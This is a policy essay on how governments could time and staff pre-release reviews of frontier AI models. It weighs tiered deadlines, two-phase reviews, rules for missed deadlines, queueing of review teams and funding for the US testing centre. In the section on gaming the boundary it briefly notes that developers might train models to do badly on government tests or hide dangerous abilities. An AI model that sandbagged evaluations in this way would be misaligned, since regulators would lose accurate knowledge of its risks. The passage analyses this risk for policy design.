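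A frontier model with a new dangerous ability seems closer to the device than to the drug, because its reviewers have no settled list of evidence to ask for. But the drug pattern could also appear if the trusted partners in the June order pressed for the first strong hacking model, much as patients press for a first treatment. Once they had it, they would have less reason to press for a second.

If AI followed the device pattern exactly, A's review would take 34% longer than B's. If B's review took 45 days, A's would take about 60, and A's lead would shrink from 40 days to about 25. B would release first only if its review lasted about 118 days or more (40 ÷ 0.34). But if A were only ten days ahead, a 30-day review for B would be enough to put B first.

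### What reviewers can test in 14, 30 or 90 days

A regulator should set the number of days according to how long the tests take, but there is little public evidence on that. Britain's AI Security Institute has no guaranteed testing period. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to give it access.

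Some tests are quick to run once they exist. The testing company Gray Swan runs new models through benchmarks whose questions it keeps private, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 ordinary tasks. Others measure how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, the figures were 8.0% for cheating, 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. Computers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, so a prepared reviewer could probably finish these tests in days.

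Tests that involve people take longer, as do tests of how agents behave over weeks. The table gives a rough judgement of what reviewers can do in each period, assuming their tests are ready on day 1.

| Hazard | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Standard hacking tasks; known ways around safeguards | Experts attack realistic copies of company networks; one repair and retest | Long operations by many agents working together |
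| Biological and chemical weapons | Question sets; automated attacks on safeguards | Specialists try to get usable help over many sessions | A small trial of whether novices do better with the model than without it |
| Loss of control | Standard tests for cheating and deception | Agents work on tasks lasting days, and reviewers read the logs | Problems that appear only when many copies interact for weeks |

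Fourteen days looks too short for anything beyond screening when a model is near the threshold of danger. A 30-day review allows serious testing of hacking capabilities but is weakest at assessing loss of control. Ninety days could still be too short for a laboratory trial of biological uplift, since testers would first have to recruit participants and get ethics board approval.

More days also bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose testers have a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw on each day that they search for it:

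Chance of finding the flaw by day t = 1 − 0.97^t

If testers had a 3% chance of finding a particular problem each day, they would find it 35% of the time in 14 days, 60% in 30 and 94% in 90. The 3% is invented, and a real search probably slows down as testers run out of ideas. Amazon, for example, still found a problem in Fable 5 after long testing before launch.

The formula also implies that three teams searching independently for 30 days find as much as one team in 90. A regulator could therefore give every model the same 30 days and assign three times as many testers to the dangerous ones. Those models would get more scrutiny without any firm's lead over its competitors changing. The FDA's priority system already works partly this way, since its policy describes the designation as a way to direct attention and resources.

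Extra testers can't shorten every test. Observing agents at work for six weeks takes six weeks, however many people do it. A testing body with a small staff might also have to take the extra testers from another company's review. Still, a regulator that wants longer reviews for dangerous models should first have to show that adding testers wouldn't be enough.

### Firms A and B under four designs

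As before, A's model is ready on day 0 and B's on day 40, and a day's lead is worth $20 million. Under the first design, both models get 30 days. The other designs all have a 90-day tier for dangerous models.

| Design | Review days for A | Review days for B | A releases | B releases | Who is first | A's loss relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-day deadline | 30 | 30 | Day 30 | Day 70 | A, by 40 days | Nothing |
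| Tiers, with B just under the boundary | 90 | 30 | Day 90 | Day 70 | B, by 20 days | $1.2 billion |
| Tiers, with both models above the boundary | 90 | 90 | Day 90 | Day 130 | A, by 40 days | Nothing |
| Tiers, with both above the boundary and reviewers who have learned from A's model | 90 | 45 | Day 90 | Day 85 | B, by 5 days | $900 million |

The single deadline and the tiers that give both A and B 90 days leave the same lead, so they are equally neutral. The choice between them depends on safety and on how long customers should wait.

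When B's model falls just under the boundary, whether the 60-day difference in timelines is fair depends on whether the two models really differ. If A's model can take over a power station's controls and B's can't, the 60-day difference follows from the purpose of the review. If their scores are 61 and 59, the 60-day difference is mostly due to luck.

The design in which reviewers have learned is the hardest to defend. The two models are equally dangerous and belong to the same tier, and everyone has followed the rules. B overtakes A only because the testers learned how to do the job by reviewing A. A also waits twice as long as B, a far larger gap than the 34% in medical devices.

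Publishing better guidance after A's review would make this worse, because only B and later firms could use it. Reviewers need to write their tests before the first dangerous model arrives. They could use the optional early copy described above to set up their equipment. A government could also pay for tests of abilities that no model has yet, much as Scale AI built its chemistry questions for the American testing centre.

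Lessons that come too late for the start of A's review should still help with the rest of it. When B files on day 40, A has 50 days left. If the new methods halve the remaining work, A finishes on day 65 instead of day 90 and keeps a 20-day lead over B. A rule could require reviewers who shorten a test for one company to shorten it for every company whose review is still open.

### Gaming the boundary

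Developers will try to keep their models just below any boundary that would add 60 days to their timeline. Sometimes the regulator wants them to do this. If B removes its model's ability to write working attacks in order to stay in the lower tier, and the ability stays removed, the model is safer as a result.

A developer could hide an ability by submitting a model without the tools that make it dangerous, or by training it to do badly on tests that resemble the government's. It could also release a weaker version after a 30-day review, win the first customers, and then put the stronger version through a 90-day review. Comparing each update with the last reviewed version, as annawang suggests for internal use, would detect the upgrade, but the developer would keep the customers it had already won.

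The amount of computing power used in training is harder to fake than a test score. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes two compute thresholds that regulators have used as stand-ins for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the US, Executive Order 14110 (2023) set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A developer usually knows before training whether it will cross a threshold, so it can plan for the longer review.

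Computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties for any licensing scheme, because a threshold based on computing power may fail to filter out safe models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds and notes that what counts as frontier also depends on a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. Two models trained with equal computing power could pose very different risks if only one has access to the internet.

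A regulator could instead replace the sudden jump in waiting time with a gradual increase. Suppose a model that scores 50 on the hacking test waits 30 days, and each further point adds three days until the wait reaches 90 days at a score of 70. A, with 61 points, would wait 63 days, and B, with 59, would wait 57. A would lose six days of its lead instead of 60, releasing on day 63, with B following on day 97.

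But under a sliding scale, every point is worth three days, or $60 million, to every company, so developers would dispute scores that nobody would have questioned under two broad tiers. The scale also implies that a model with 61 points needs exactly three more days of testing than a model with 60, and no test is that precise. It replaces a few disputes over very large sums with many over smaller ones, which is probably an improvement only if the test is reliable and companies can't easily train for it.

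### Hazard levels set by the government

Developers already sort their models by risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds thresholds for abilities that would pose severe risks without new safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control.

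A government couldn't safely use these tiers to set review periods. Each company would be choosing its own wait, and a company with a cautious definition of danger would wait longer than a careless rival. Companies can also change their policies at awkward moments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its safety framework after Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber risk. The revision may well make the company safer, since it comes with new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs. But if the threshold had also determined whether Astra waited 30 days or 90, people outside OpenAI would not have trusted the timing.

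*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would take the job away from the companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal models the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the threshold in the June order covers only cyber. The agencies would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

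Publication would address one of the main complaints about the American arrangement, because a developer could at least see what puts a model in a higher level. The agencies would probably have to keep the test questions themselves secret, or companies would train their models for them. Biosafety levels are also easier to apply than AI levels, because a laboratory knows which germ it has, while a developer may not know what its model can do until someone prompts it in the right way.

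The proposal ties the levels to safeguards but sets no review periods, so someone would still have to decide how many days a review at each level should take. It would also place independent federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, where they would test safeguards during development. The examiners would already know a good deal about a model by the time it was ready, so the final review could be shorter. This would apply to every company with resident examiners, including those with no previous relationship with the government's testers. A newcomer without resident examiners might need a longer review for a model at the same level.

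*Certified Safe* suggests replacing general levels with requirements agreed separately for each model. Before and during training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a list of conditions for release and a plan of experiments to meet them. This would fit the tests to the model much more closely, but it would also turn each review into a negotiation, in which an experienced company would have an advantage over a newcomer.

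### A short first phase and a second on written findings

A regulator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by reviewing every covered model for 30 days and extending the review only if reviewers find a specific danger in that time. The extension might last up to 60 days, so that no review takes more than 90. Merger control has two phases for similar reasons.

The main gain is that reviewers classify the model after testing it instead of before. The models that scored 61 and 59 each had a standard error of three points. If testers repeat the test nine times during the first phase, and the errors are independent, the standard error of each average falls to one point. If the averages are still 61 and 59, the chance that B's model is actually better at hacking drops from one in three to about 8%. The 60-day decision then no longer depends on a single noisy score, though repetition can't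 help if the test measures the wrong thing.

To open the second phase, officials should have to put four things in writing:

- the hazard, with its level on a published scale;
- the test result that shows it;
- the further tests or repairs that would settle the matter;
- the number of days that these need, up to 60.

The testers should recommend and a different official should decide, as at the FDA. The review then ends when the listed work is done. If someone discovers a separate problem before then, the official can amend the finding but can't extend the review past day 90. The earlier model clause, which stops repairs and agreed extensions at day 50, would still apply to any AI model that stays in the first phase.

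Because both firms spend the same 30 days in the first phase, only the second can change A's lead. If officials need 20 more days for A's model and none for B's, A releases on day 50 and stays 20 days ahead. It loses $400 million relative to B, but it knows which test result caused the loss. If officials need all 60 days of the second phase for A's model, A releases on day 90, 20 days after B, as it would under tiers. The hybrid therefore makes a reversal less likely when the remaining work is short, but it can't rule one out. If a reversal does happen, A has a specific test result to challenge.

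If reviewers made no mistakes in the earlier ten-model example, they would send only the two dangerous models to a full second phase, and the ten developers would wait a total of 420 days. If they also sent two of the safer models there by mistake, the total would rise to 540 days, still 360 fewer than under a 90-day deadline for every model.

The first phase is still longer than some models need. Reviewers could let the safest ones leave review early, but that would bring back the unequal waits the common phase is meant to prevent. If B left after 14 days and A stayed for 30, A's lead would fall from 40 days to 24. A regulator that allows early exits should make them automatic for any model that scores below a published threshold, so that officials can't choose who benefits.

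Reviewers who are running late may also write a weakly supported finding on day 29 to gain time. American merger officials issue second requests in only about 2% of deals, but an AI regulator would open second phases much more often, because the threshold for coverage already excludes most harmless models. If half of all covered models went to a second phase, many developers would treat the 30-day review as a formality and plan for 90 days. The regulator should publish the rate every few months, along with how often the second phase confirmed the danger described in the finding. If it rarely did, either the first-phase tests are poor or officials are using findings to gain time.

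## Deciding what happens when the deadline passes

The two-phase design doesn't specify what happens if the reviewers haven't finished by day 30. If they are late because they have found a specific danger, they can write it down and start the second phase. But they might be late because a tester resigned or because three companies filed in the same week. That kind of delay provides no information about the model, but it still harms the developer if the model is kept off the market, or puts the public at risk if the model goes on sale half-tested.

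### Four rules and where they already apply

The simplest rule lets the developer release the model once the deadline passes. EU merger law follows this approach, treating a merger as cleared if the European Commission makes no decision within its time limits. The Commission seldom lets that happen, because it can open a Phase II investigation or prolong the talks before filing.

American towns and counties face a similar rule when a phone company wants to add equipment to an existing tower. Under Federal Communications Commission rules from 2014, a local government has 60 days to decide on a change that doesn't substantially enlarge the tower. If it misses the deadline, the application is "deemed granted" once the company gives written notice. The Commission was more cautious about new sites, and declined to make approval automatic when it set time limits for small antennas in 2018. A company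 whose application is overdue has to go to court, where the missed deadline counts in its favour. Automatic approval therefore applies where the worst likely result is a slightly larger tower, whereas releasing a frontier model could cause much more serious harm.

A rule can instead keep the product off the market until the reviewer decides. American drug law has done this since 1962, after thalidomide nearly reached the market under an older rule that let a company sell its drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. An American company had applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, doubted the safety data and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still holding it up more than a year later, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey used the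 completeness check because she had no straightforward way to take more time. AI reviewers would probably try the same under an automatic-release rule, but the two-day limit on completeness checks proposed earlier would stop them, so they need an honest way to ask for an extension.

A missed deadline can also have no legal effect beyond appearing in a public report. The FDA's current time goals for drugs work this way. No law requires the agency to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. When the agency misses one, its annual performance figures get slightly worse, and the company keeps waiting because it needs approval. American AI developers don't need approval, so under a voluntary scheme the same rule would leave them free to release their models. In July, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved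 OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

The remaining option is a single limited extension. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. It can extend the investigation once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. Companies sometimes withdraw and refile when the Committee runs short of time, so the whole process can take longer than these limits suggest.

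To compare the rules, suppose firm A files on day 0 but the government's testers are busy until day 25. A full review takes 30 days of work, so firm A's would finish on day 55. Firm B files on day 40, when testers are available, and releases on day 70. The example again uses an invented value of $20 million for each day's lead.

| Rule for a missed 30-day deadline | A releases | Days of testing before release | A's lead | A's loss relative to B |
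|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | Day 30 | 5 | 40 days | Nothing |
| Release barred until the review ends | Day 55 | 30 | 15 days | $500 million |
| One 15-day extension, then release | Day 45 | 20 | 25 days | $300 million |
| No legal effect, voluntary scheme | Day 30, unless A chooses to wait | 5 | 40 days | Nothing |
| No legal effect, approval required | Day 55 | 30 | 15 days | $500 million |

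### OpenAI's release clause

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal legislation. The plan would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but only once CAISI had the expertise and staff to do it. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

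This clause would spare the developer some embarrassment, even though CAISI could not stop a release after a completed review either. OpenAI wants companies to publish an evaluation's findings and explain how they responded, which would put pressure on a company that ignores a serious warning. But an unfinished review may produce no findings to publish.

The clause also fits awkwardly with another part of the plan, under which federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not been through a "recognized safety evaluation". A developer whose review ran out of time could sell to everyone except the government, which is a kind of penalty. OpenAI wants companies to be able to use outside evaluators before or alongside CAISI. An outside report might count as a recognised evaluation, but the plan doesn't specify this.

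In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that under OpenAI's clause "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest", because models are released even when the testers have more than they can handle. Khan would either give CAISI enough money to meet its deadlines or replace the automatic release with a time-limited extension. OpenAI's condition that CAISI must be ready first partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't help if testers leave a year later or the number of models doubles.

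The best argument for the clause is that if a model had to wait until its review was finished, an agency with too few testers could block its release without finding anything wrong. Congress could cause this by cutting the agency's budget. Officials who disliked a company could also keep postponing its model's review, and the company would have no decision to appeal. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid putting "a single government censor" between a company and its release, but considers the loss of any hard stop a real drawback for safety.

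A limited extension prevents an indefinite wait. It helps if the testers are two weeks behind, but if they are six months behind, it only delays the untested release from day 30 to day 45.

The choice of rule also affects who wants the reviewer to be well funded. When a product can't go on sale without a decision, its maker loses money every day it waits and has a reason to pay for more reviewers. This is roughly what happened with drugs. Companies began paying review fees in 1992, and in 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Under automatic release, a developer has much less reason to want a well-staffed reviewer, and a careless developer might prefer a slow one.

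### What deadlines did to drug approvals

Time goals made the FDA faster. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Edward Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. They found that 14% of these drugs, compared with 3% of the others, were later withdrawn from the market or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

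According to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, the FDA prepared a rebuttal and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". He published the raw data with a 151-page memo. The corrected figures cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15% had a serious problem, compared with 5% of the other 226.

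The correction reduced the gap between the two rates only slightly, from 11 percentage points to ten, but it reduced their ratio from almost five to three. The corrected rates represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few overlooked warnings change the rates noticeably. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap is two to 18 points.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, covering a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the review goes wrong in its late stages, when officials should be settling the label warnings and the plans for managing risks. Officials have reason to hurry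 because anyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can punish it quickly, while a poor decision may take years to come to light.

All of this evidence is observational. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those drugs might have caused more problems whatever the review schedule. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical matching to compare similar drugs, but matching can't adjust for unrecorded differences.

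Calendar deadlines offer a useful check because they don't depend on how difficult a drug is to review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no formal rule requires it. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice its share of the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed drugs. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because companies might time their applications so that particular kinds of drug come up for decision in December. But together the studies make it fairly likely that rushing does some harm.

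Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over time, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before the final go-ahead. An AI reviewer could similarly recheck a sample of the reviews its testers finished in the last two days.

With AI, the most likely mistake is that a tester hurriedly marks a review complete on day 29. A tester who will be blamed for missing the deadline has a reason to sign off on half-finished work. In that respect, releasing a model with its review openly unfinished is better than rushing to clear it, because customers then know what hasn't been tested. Having enough testers would be better still. The 2008 paper, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk.

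### How many teams a deadline needs

Suppose developers file 20 models a year and one team of testers spends 30 days on each. That makes 20 × 30 = 600 days of work a year. Two teams have 730 days between them, so they would be busy 600 ÷ 730 = 82% of the time.

It isn't, because models don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each waits its turn, the average wait for a team is roughly:

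Average wait = ½ × P × S ÷ (c − a)

Here S is the length of a review (30 days) and c is the number of teams. The average number of teams needed at any one time is a, which is 600 ÷ 365 = 1.64. P is the chance that a new model finds every team busy. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how to calculate it for telephone exchanges about a century ago:

With two teams, P = a² ÷ (2 + a)

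With three teams, P = a³ ÷ (6 + 4a + a²)

With two teams, P is 0.74 and the average wait is ½ × 0.74 × 30 ÷ 0.36, or about 31 days. With three teams, P is 0.29 and the wait is ½ × 0.29 × 30 ÷ 1.36, or about three days. A third team cuts the wait by nine-tenths, but the teams are then busy only 55% of the time, which a budget official might well question. The ½ in the formula assumes that every review takes exactly 30 days. If review lengths vary widely, both waits can double.

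Two teams also leave almost no room for reviews to take longer than planned. If reviews take 33 days instead of 30, the average wait rises from 31 days to 74.

The queue affects companies unevenly even if every official is fair. With two teams, about a quarter of models start review immediately. The rest wait 42 days on average, longer than the review itself, only because of when they filed. Real waits could be longer, since companies respond to one another and their releases tend to cluster. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, appeared 17 days apart.

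If developers can release on day 30, the shortage of testers means that some models are released untested instead of waiting longer. If every team is busy when a developer files, the model can't get a full 30-day review in time. Assuming testers don't start reviews they can't finish, these models leave the queue, and another of Erlang's formulas gives the share of all models that miss a full review. With two teams, that share is a² ÷ (2 + 2a + a²), or 34%.

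| Teams | Average wait if release has to wait for the review | Models a year released without a full review, if release is allowed on day 30 | The same, with one 15-day extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 days | 7 of 20 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 3 days | 3 of 20 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Less than a day | 1 of 20 | Fewer than 1 |

The last column is approximate because it assumes that review lengths vary randomly around an average of 30 days. Even so, hiring a third team prevents more untested releases than a 15-day extension does, and it keeps nobody waiting.

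### What CAISI can afford

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by counting part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Monitoring the field and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million of that, more than Congress currently gives the centre for all its work.

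These estimates also give a rough idea of how many people CAISI can employ. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. Its allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing raise that to about $454,000, so $10 million pays for 22 people. If a review team has ten members, CAISI could afford two teams and almost nobody else. Ten is an invented figure, but a modest one for a team that has to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. CAISI also has standards to write and Chinese models to study, so it probably can't spare even two teams for reviews.

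At that rate, a third team would cost about $4.5 million a year. In the example, it would save each of 20 models 28 days of waiting, at about $8,000 per day saved. The lowest value of a day's lead in the earlier calculations was $1.25 million. A company doesn't lose a day of its lead for every day it waits, because its rivals wait too, but the gap between the two figures is so large that this hardly matters.

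CAISI may get more money. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, report that the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, enough for about 60 people on the same assumptions. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

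Khan expects experts to be harder to get than computing power, because AI companies pay them much more. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April, the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They may do useful work there, but their departure would be a noticeable loss for a centre that can pay for about 22 people.

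CAISI's silence is also a problem for any rule that relies on public reporting. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to ABC News, it had stopped by November. If CAISI publishes nothing about the models it has tested, it is unlikely to disclose which models it didn't get to.

### A rule for unfinished reviews

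A workable rule would distinguish between reviewers who need more time and those who have identified a danger. If reviewers have described a specific danger in writing by day 30, the second phase begins and the model's release is delayed. If they haven't, they could take one 15-day extension, provided they list the unfinished tests and explain the delay. This extension should count towards the day-50 limit in the model clause, so that officials can't add it to the other extensions.

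After the extension, the developer could release the model. The reviewer would publish a short notice naming the tests it had not completed, and then continue them. The notice would discourage developers from filing in the busiest week of the year to avoid scrutiny, since customers such as banks might hesitate to buy a model whose hacking tests were unfinished. The rule on pausing the clock already deals with developers who cause delays by answering slowly.

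Release by default should let the developer sell the model without preventing officials from intervening later. Under European merger rules, a missed deadline leaves officials little room to reopen a case. In the United States, companies may complete a merger once the waiting period ends, but officials can still challenge it later. The American approach suits AI better because a developer can switch off a closed model if the remaining tests go badly. Release by default is much harder to justify for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

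The hardest case is a model that reaches day 90 with a written finding still unresolved. Automatic release would allow the sale of a model that the government has evidence against, while an indefinite bar would again let officials stop a company by doing nothing. A named official should have to decide in writing by that day whether to allow release, and a company that is refused should have a quick route to court. This would need a statute. If the official makes no decision, the developer should be free to release. A shortage of testers can excuse an unfinished test, but an official with evidence of a serious danger can reasonably be expected to sign a refusal within three months, since doing so takes an afternoon.

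## Deciding who is reviewed first and who releases first

A shortage of testers can also turn a small difference in filing dates into a large difference in release dates. Suppose one team takes 30 days to review each model. Firm A files on day 0 and firm B files on day 5. A releases on day 30. The team then starts on B's model, so B releases on day 60, 30 days after A, though it filed only five days later.

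If B had cut six days of safety testing and filed the day before A, B would have released on day 29 and A on day 59. B would have gone from 30 days behind A to 30 days ahead, gaining ten days for every day of testing it skipped. At the invented rate of $20 million a day, those 60 days are worth $1.2 billion. A queue therefore multiplies the reward for racing, which an equal wait would leave unchanged.

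The rule for unfinished reviews would help B somewhat. B's 30 days would run out on day 35, and the 15-day extension would end on day 50. B could then release its model after 20 days of testing instead of 30, and A's lead would be 20 days.

### Parallel reviews, common dates and restored gaps

With a second review team, each review starts as soon as the firm files. A releases on day 30 and B on day 35, so A keeps its original five-day lead. Customers get B's model 25 days sooner than they would with a queue.

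Splitting one team between the two models also preserves the five-day gap, but only by slowing A down. After five days of full attention, A's model still needs 25 days of work, which takes 50 days at half speed, so A releases on day 55. B's model then needs five more days of full attention, so B still releases on day 60.

Alternatively, all firms that file within a week of the first filing could release on the same day, once the last of their reviews ends. That would be day 60 with one review team or day 35 with two. The reviewer could also restore the original five-day gap by finishing its review of A's model on day 30 and holding the release until day 55.

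| Rule | A releases | B releases | A's lead | Gain from filing one day before a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, in order of filing | Day 30 | Day 60 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Two teams in parallel | Day 30 | Day 35 | 5 days | 1 day |
| One team, split between the models | Day 55 | Day 60 | 5 days | 1 day |
| One team, common release date | Day 60 | Day 60 | None | None within the window |
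| Two teams, common release date | Day 35 | Day 35 | None | None within the window |
| One team, original gap restored | Day 55 | Day 60 | 5 days | 1 day |

With one team, B's model comes out on day 60 under every rule in the table, so the remedies only delay A's model. Customers wait 25 or 30 days longer for it and get nothing in return.

Any rule that ties A's release to B's review also gives B some control over when A can release. If a third firm, C, files on day 6, the common release date moves to day 90, because a single team needs until then to finish reviewing all three models. C could file a model it is in no hurry to sell, just to keep A off the market for another month.

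A common release date has one safety benefit: a developer that expects to beat its rival by a few days gains nothing by cutting a few days of tests. But a developer that might miss the filing window still has a reason to cut tests. With two review teams, a firm that files on day 7 releases on the same day as A. If it files on day 8, A releases on day 30 and the firm releases eight days later, on day 38. The reviewer could reduce this incentive by keeping the first filing secret until the window closes, so that other firms don't know which day is the last.

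### Cellular head starts in the 1980s

When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed the first American cellular networks, it had to decide whether to hold back firms that were ready early. In 1981 it created two licences for each market, one reserved for a local telephone company and one for everyone else. In the 30 largest markets, there were 52 applications for the telephone companies' licences and 141 for the others, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *MCI Cellular Telephone Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984). Telephone companies faced less competition for their licences, so they could often start service first.

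The telephone companies' rivals wanted a general ban on starting early. The FCC refused because it thought the public's need for mobile service outweighed the harm to competition. It would consider delaying a telephone company in a particular market for up to six months, but the rival had a "heavy burden" of showing that a delay served the public interest. The FCC also required telephone companies to let others resell their service, so that a rival could begin winning customers before it had its own network.

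Two rivals, MCI and Gencom, wanted the FCC to decide, before a telephone company built its network, whether to delay its launch. The FCC preferred to wait until the company applied to start operating, and the court agreed. By then the rival might be ready too, or might prefer to go second and let the telephone company pay to advertise an unfamiliar product. A reviewer of AI models that is considering a hold on A should likewise wait until A's review is nearly over, because B's model might have failed a test by then.

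In Phoenix, Metro Mobile asked the FCC to hold back NewVector, the telephone company's affiliate. The FCC refused in August 1984, and NewVector began service that month. Metro Mobile received its own licence in October but didn't open its network until March 1986, and it resold NewVector's service in the meantime. It sued NewVector for monopolising the wholesale market during NewVector's head start, which *Metro Mobile CTS v. Newvector Communications, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 1987) puts at 17 months. Metro Mobile complained that NewVector's wholesale prices left resellers no profit, and that its resale customers would have to change their phone numbers to move to Metro Mobile's network.

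Metro Mobile lost in *Metro Mobile CTS, Inc. v. NewVector Communications, Inc* (1989). The Ninth Circuit held that NewVector had no monopoly power despite having 100% of the wholesale market, because it could neither keep Metro Mobile out nor control prices for long. When NewVector's head start ended, more than 95% of the about 180,000 customers the market could eventually support had not yet signed up. Metro Mobile also conceded that it opened as late as March 1986 only because it had decided to redesign its system.

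The court was deciding whether NewVector had monopoly power, which requires much more than gaining an advantage. Its ruling therefore doesn't show that the head start made no difference.

Telephone companies also had other advantages, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. Their rivals needed the local telephone network to complete most calls. *Discriminatory Dealing with Downstream Competitors* (Reiffen, Schumann and Ward, 1997) found that where the main telephone company owned more of the connecting facilities, cellular service was worse and fewer people used it.

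Judging by the Phoenix numbers, a head start seems to do limited damage while most customers haven't chosen a supplier, which fits the European evidence on mobile telephony. The FCC's reason for refusing a general ban also applies to AI. If A's model has passed its review, customers benefit from having it, and a rival that wants A's release delayed should have to show why customers should wait.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

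The FCC also had to choose between applicants for the same licence. At first it held comparative hearings, in which a judge examined each company's plans and picked the best. *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984) supports the judges' choices in Pittsburgh and Chicago but acknowledges the method's limits. Hearings were also slow, and the FCC hoped that applicants would settle among themselves instead. According to *MobileTel, Inc. v. F.C.C*, a 1997 appeals court ruling, the FCC expected the threat of a telephone company's head start to push the other applicants into a deal.

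A hearing would be a poor way to decide which AI model to review first. It could easily take longer than the review, and officials would have to judge which company deserved to go first, which a neutral process should avoid.

For smaller markets, the FCC turned to lotteries, which Quello called "a game of chance". Although a draw takes minutes, disputes afterwards can last for years. In a case over the telephone company's licence in Portland, the FCC (1996) withdrew the licence it had granted and admitted that it had still not made a final decision ten years after the companies applied.

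Auctions came later. They give each licence to the company willing to pay the most for it, and the government keeps the money. In its 1997 report on mobile services, the FCC counted more than 1,500 new licences issued since its first report two years earlier.

If A and B filed on the same day and only one team was available, the winner of an auction for first place would release 30 days before the other company instead of 30 days after it. Companies might bid hundreds of millions of dollars for that, so the richest ones would have an advantage. One winning bid would also pay for many more review teams, at about $4.5 million each a year on the earlier estimate, which would remove the queue and the reason for an auction.

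A lottery is more suitable for same-day filings because the reviewer doesn't have to judge the companies. The loser could go first the next time it files on the same day as a rival, which may be soon, since companies release several models a year. To reduce disputes, the reviewer should publish the rules in advance and check that each filing is complete before the draw.

### Satellite processing rounds

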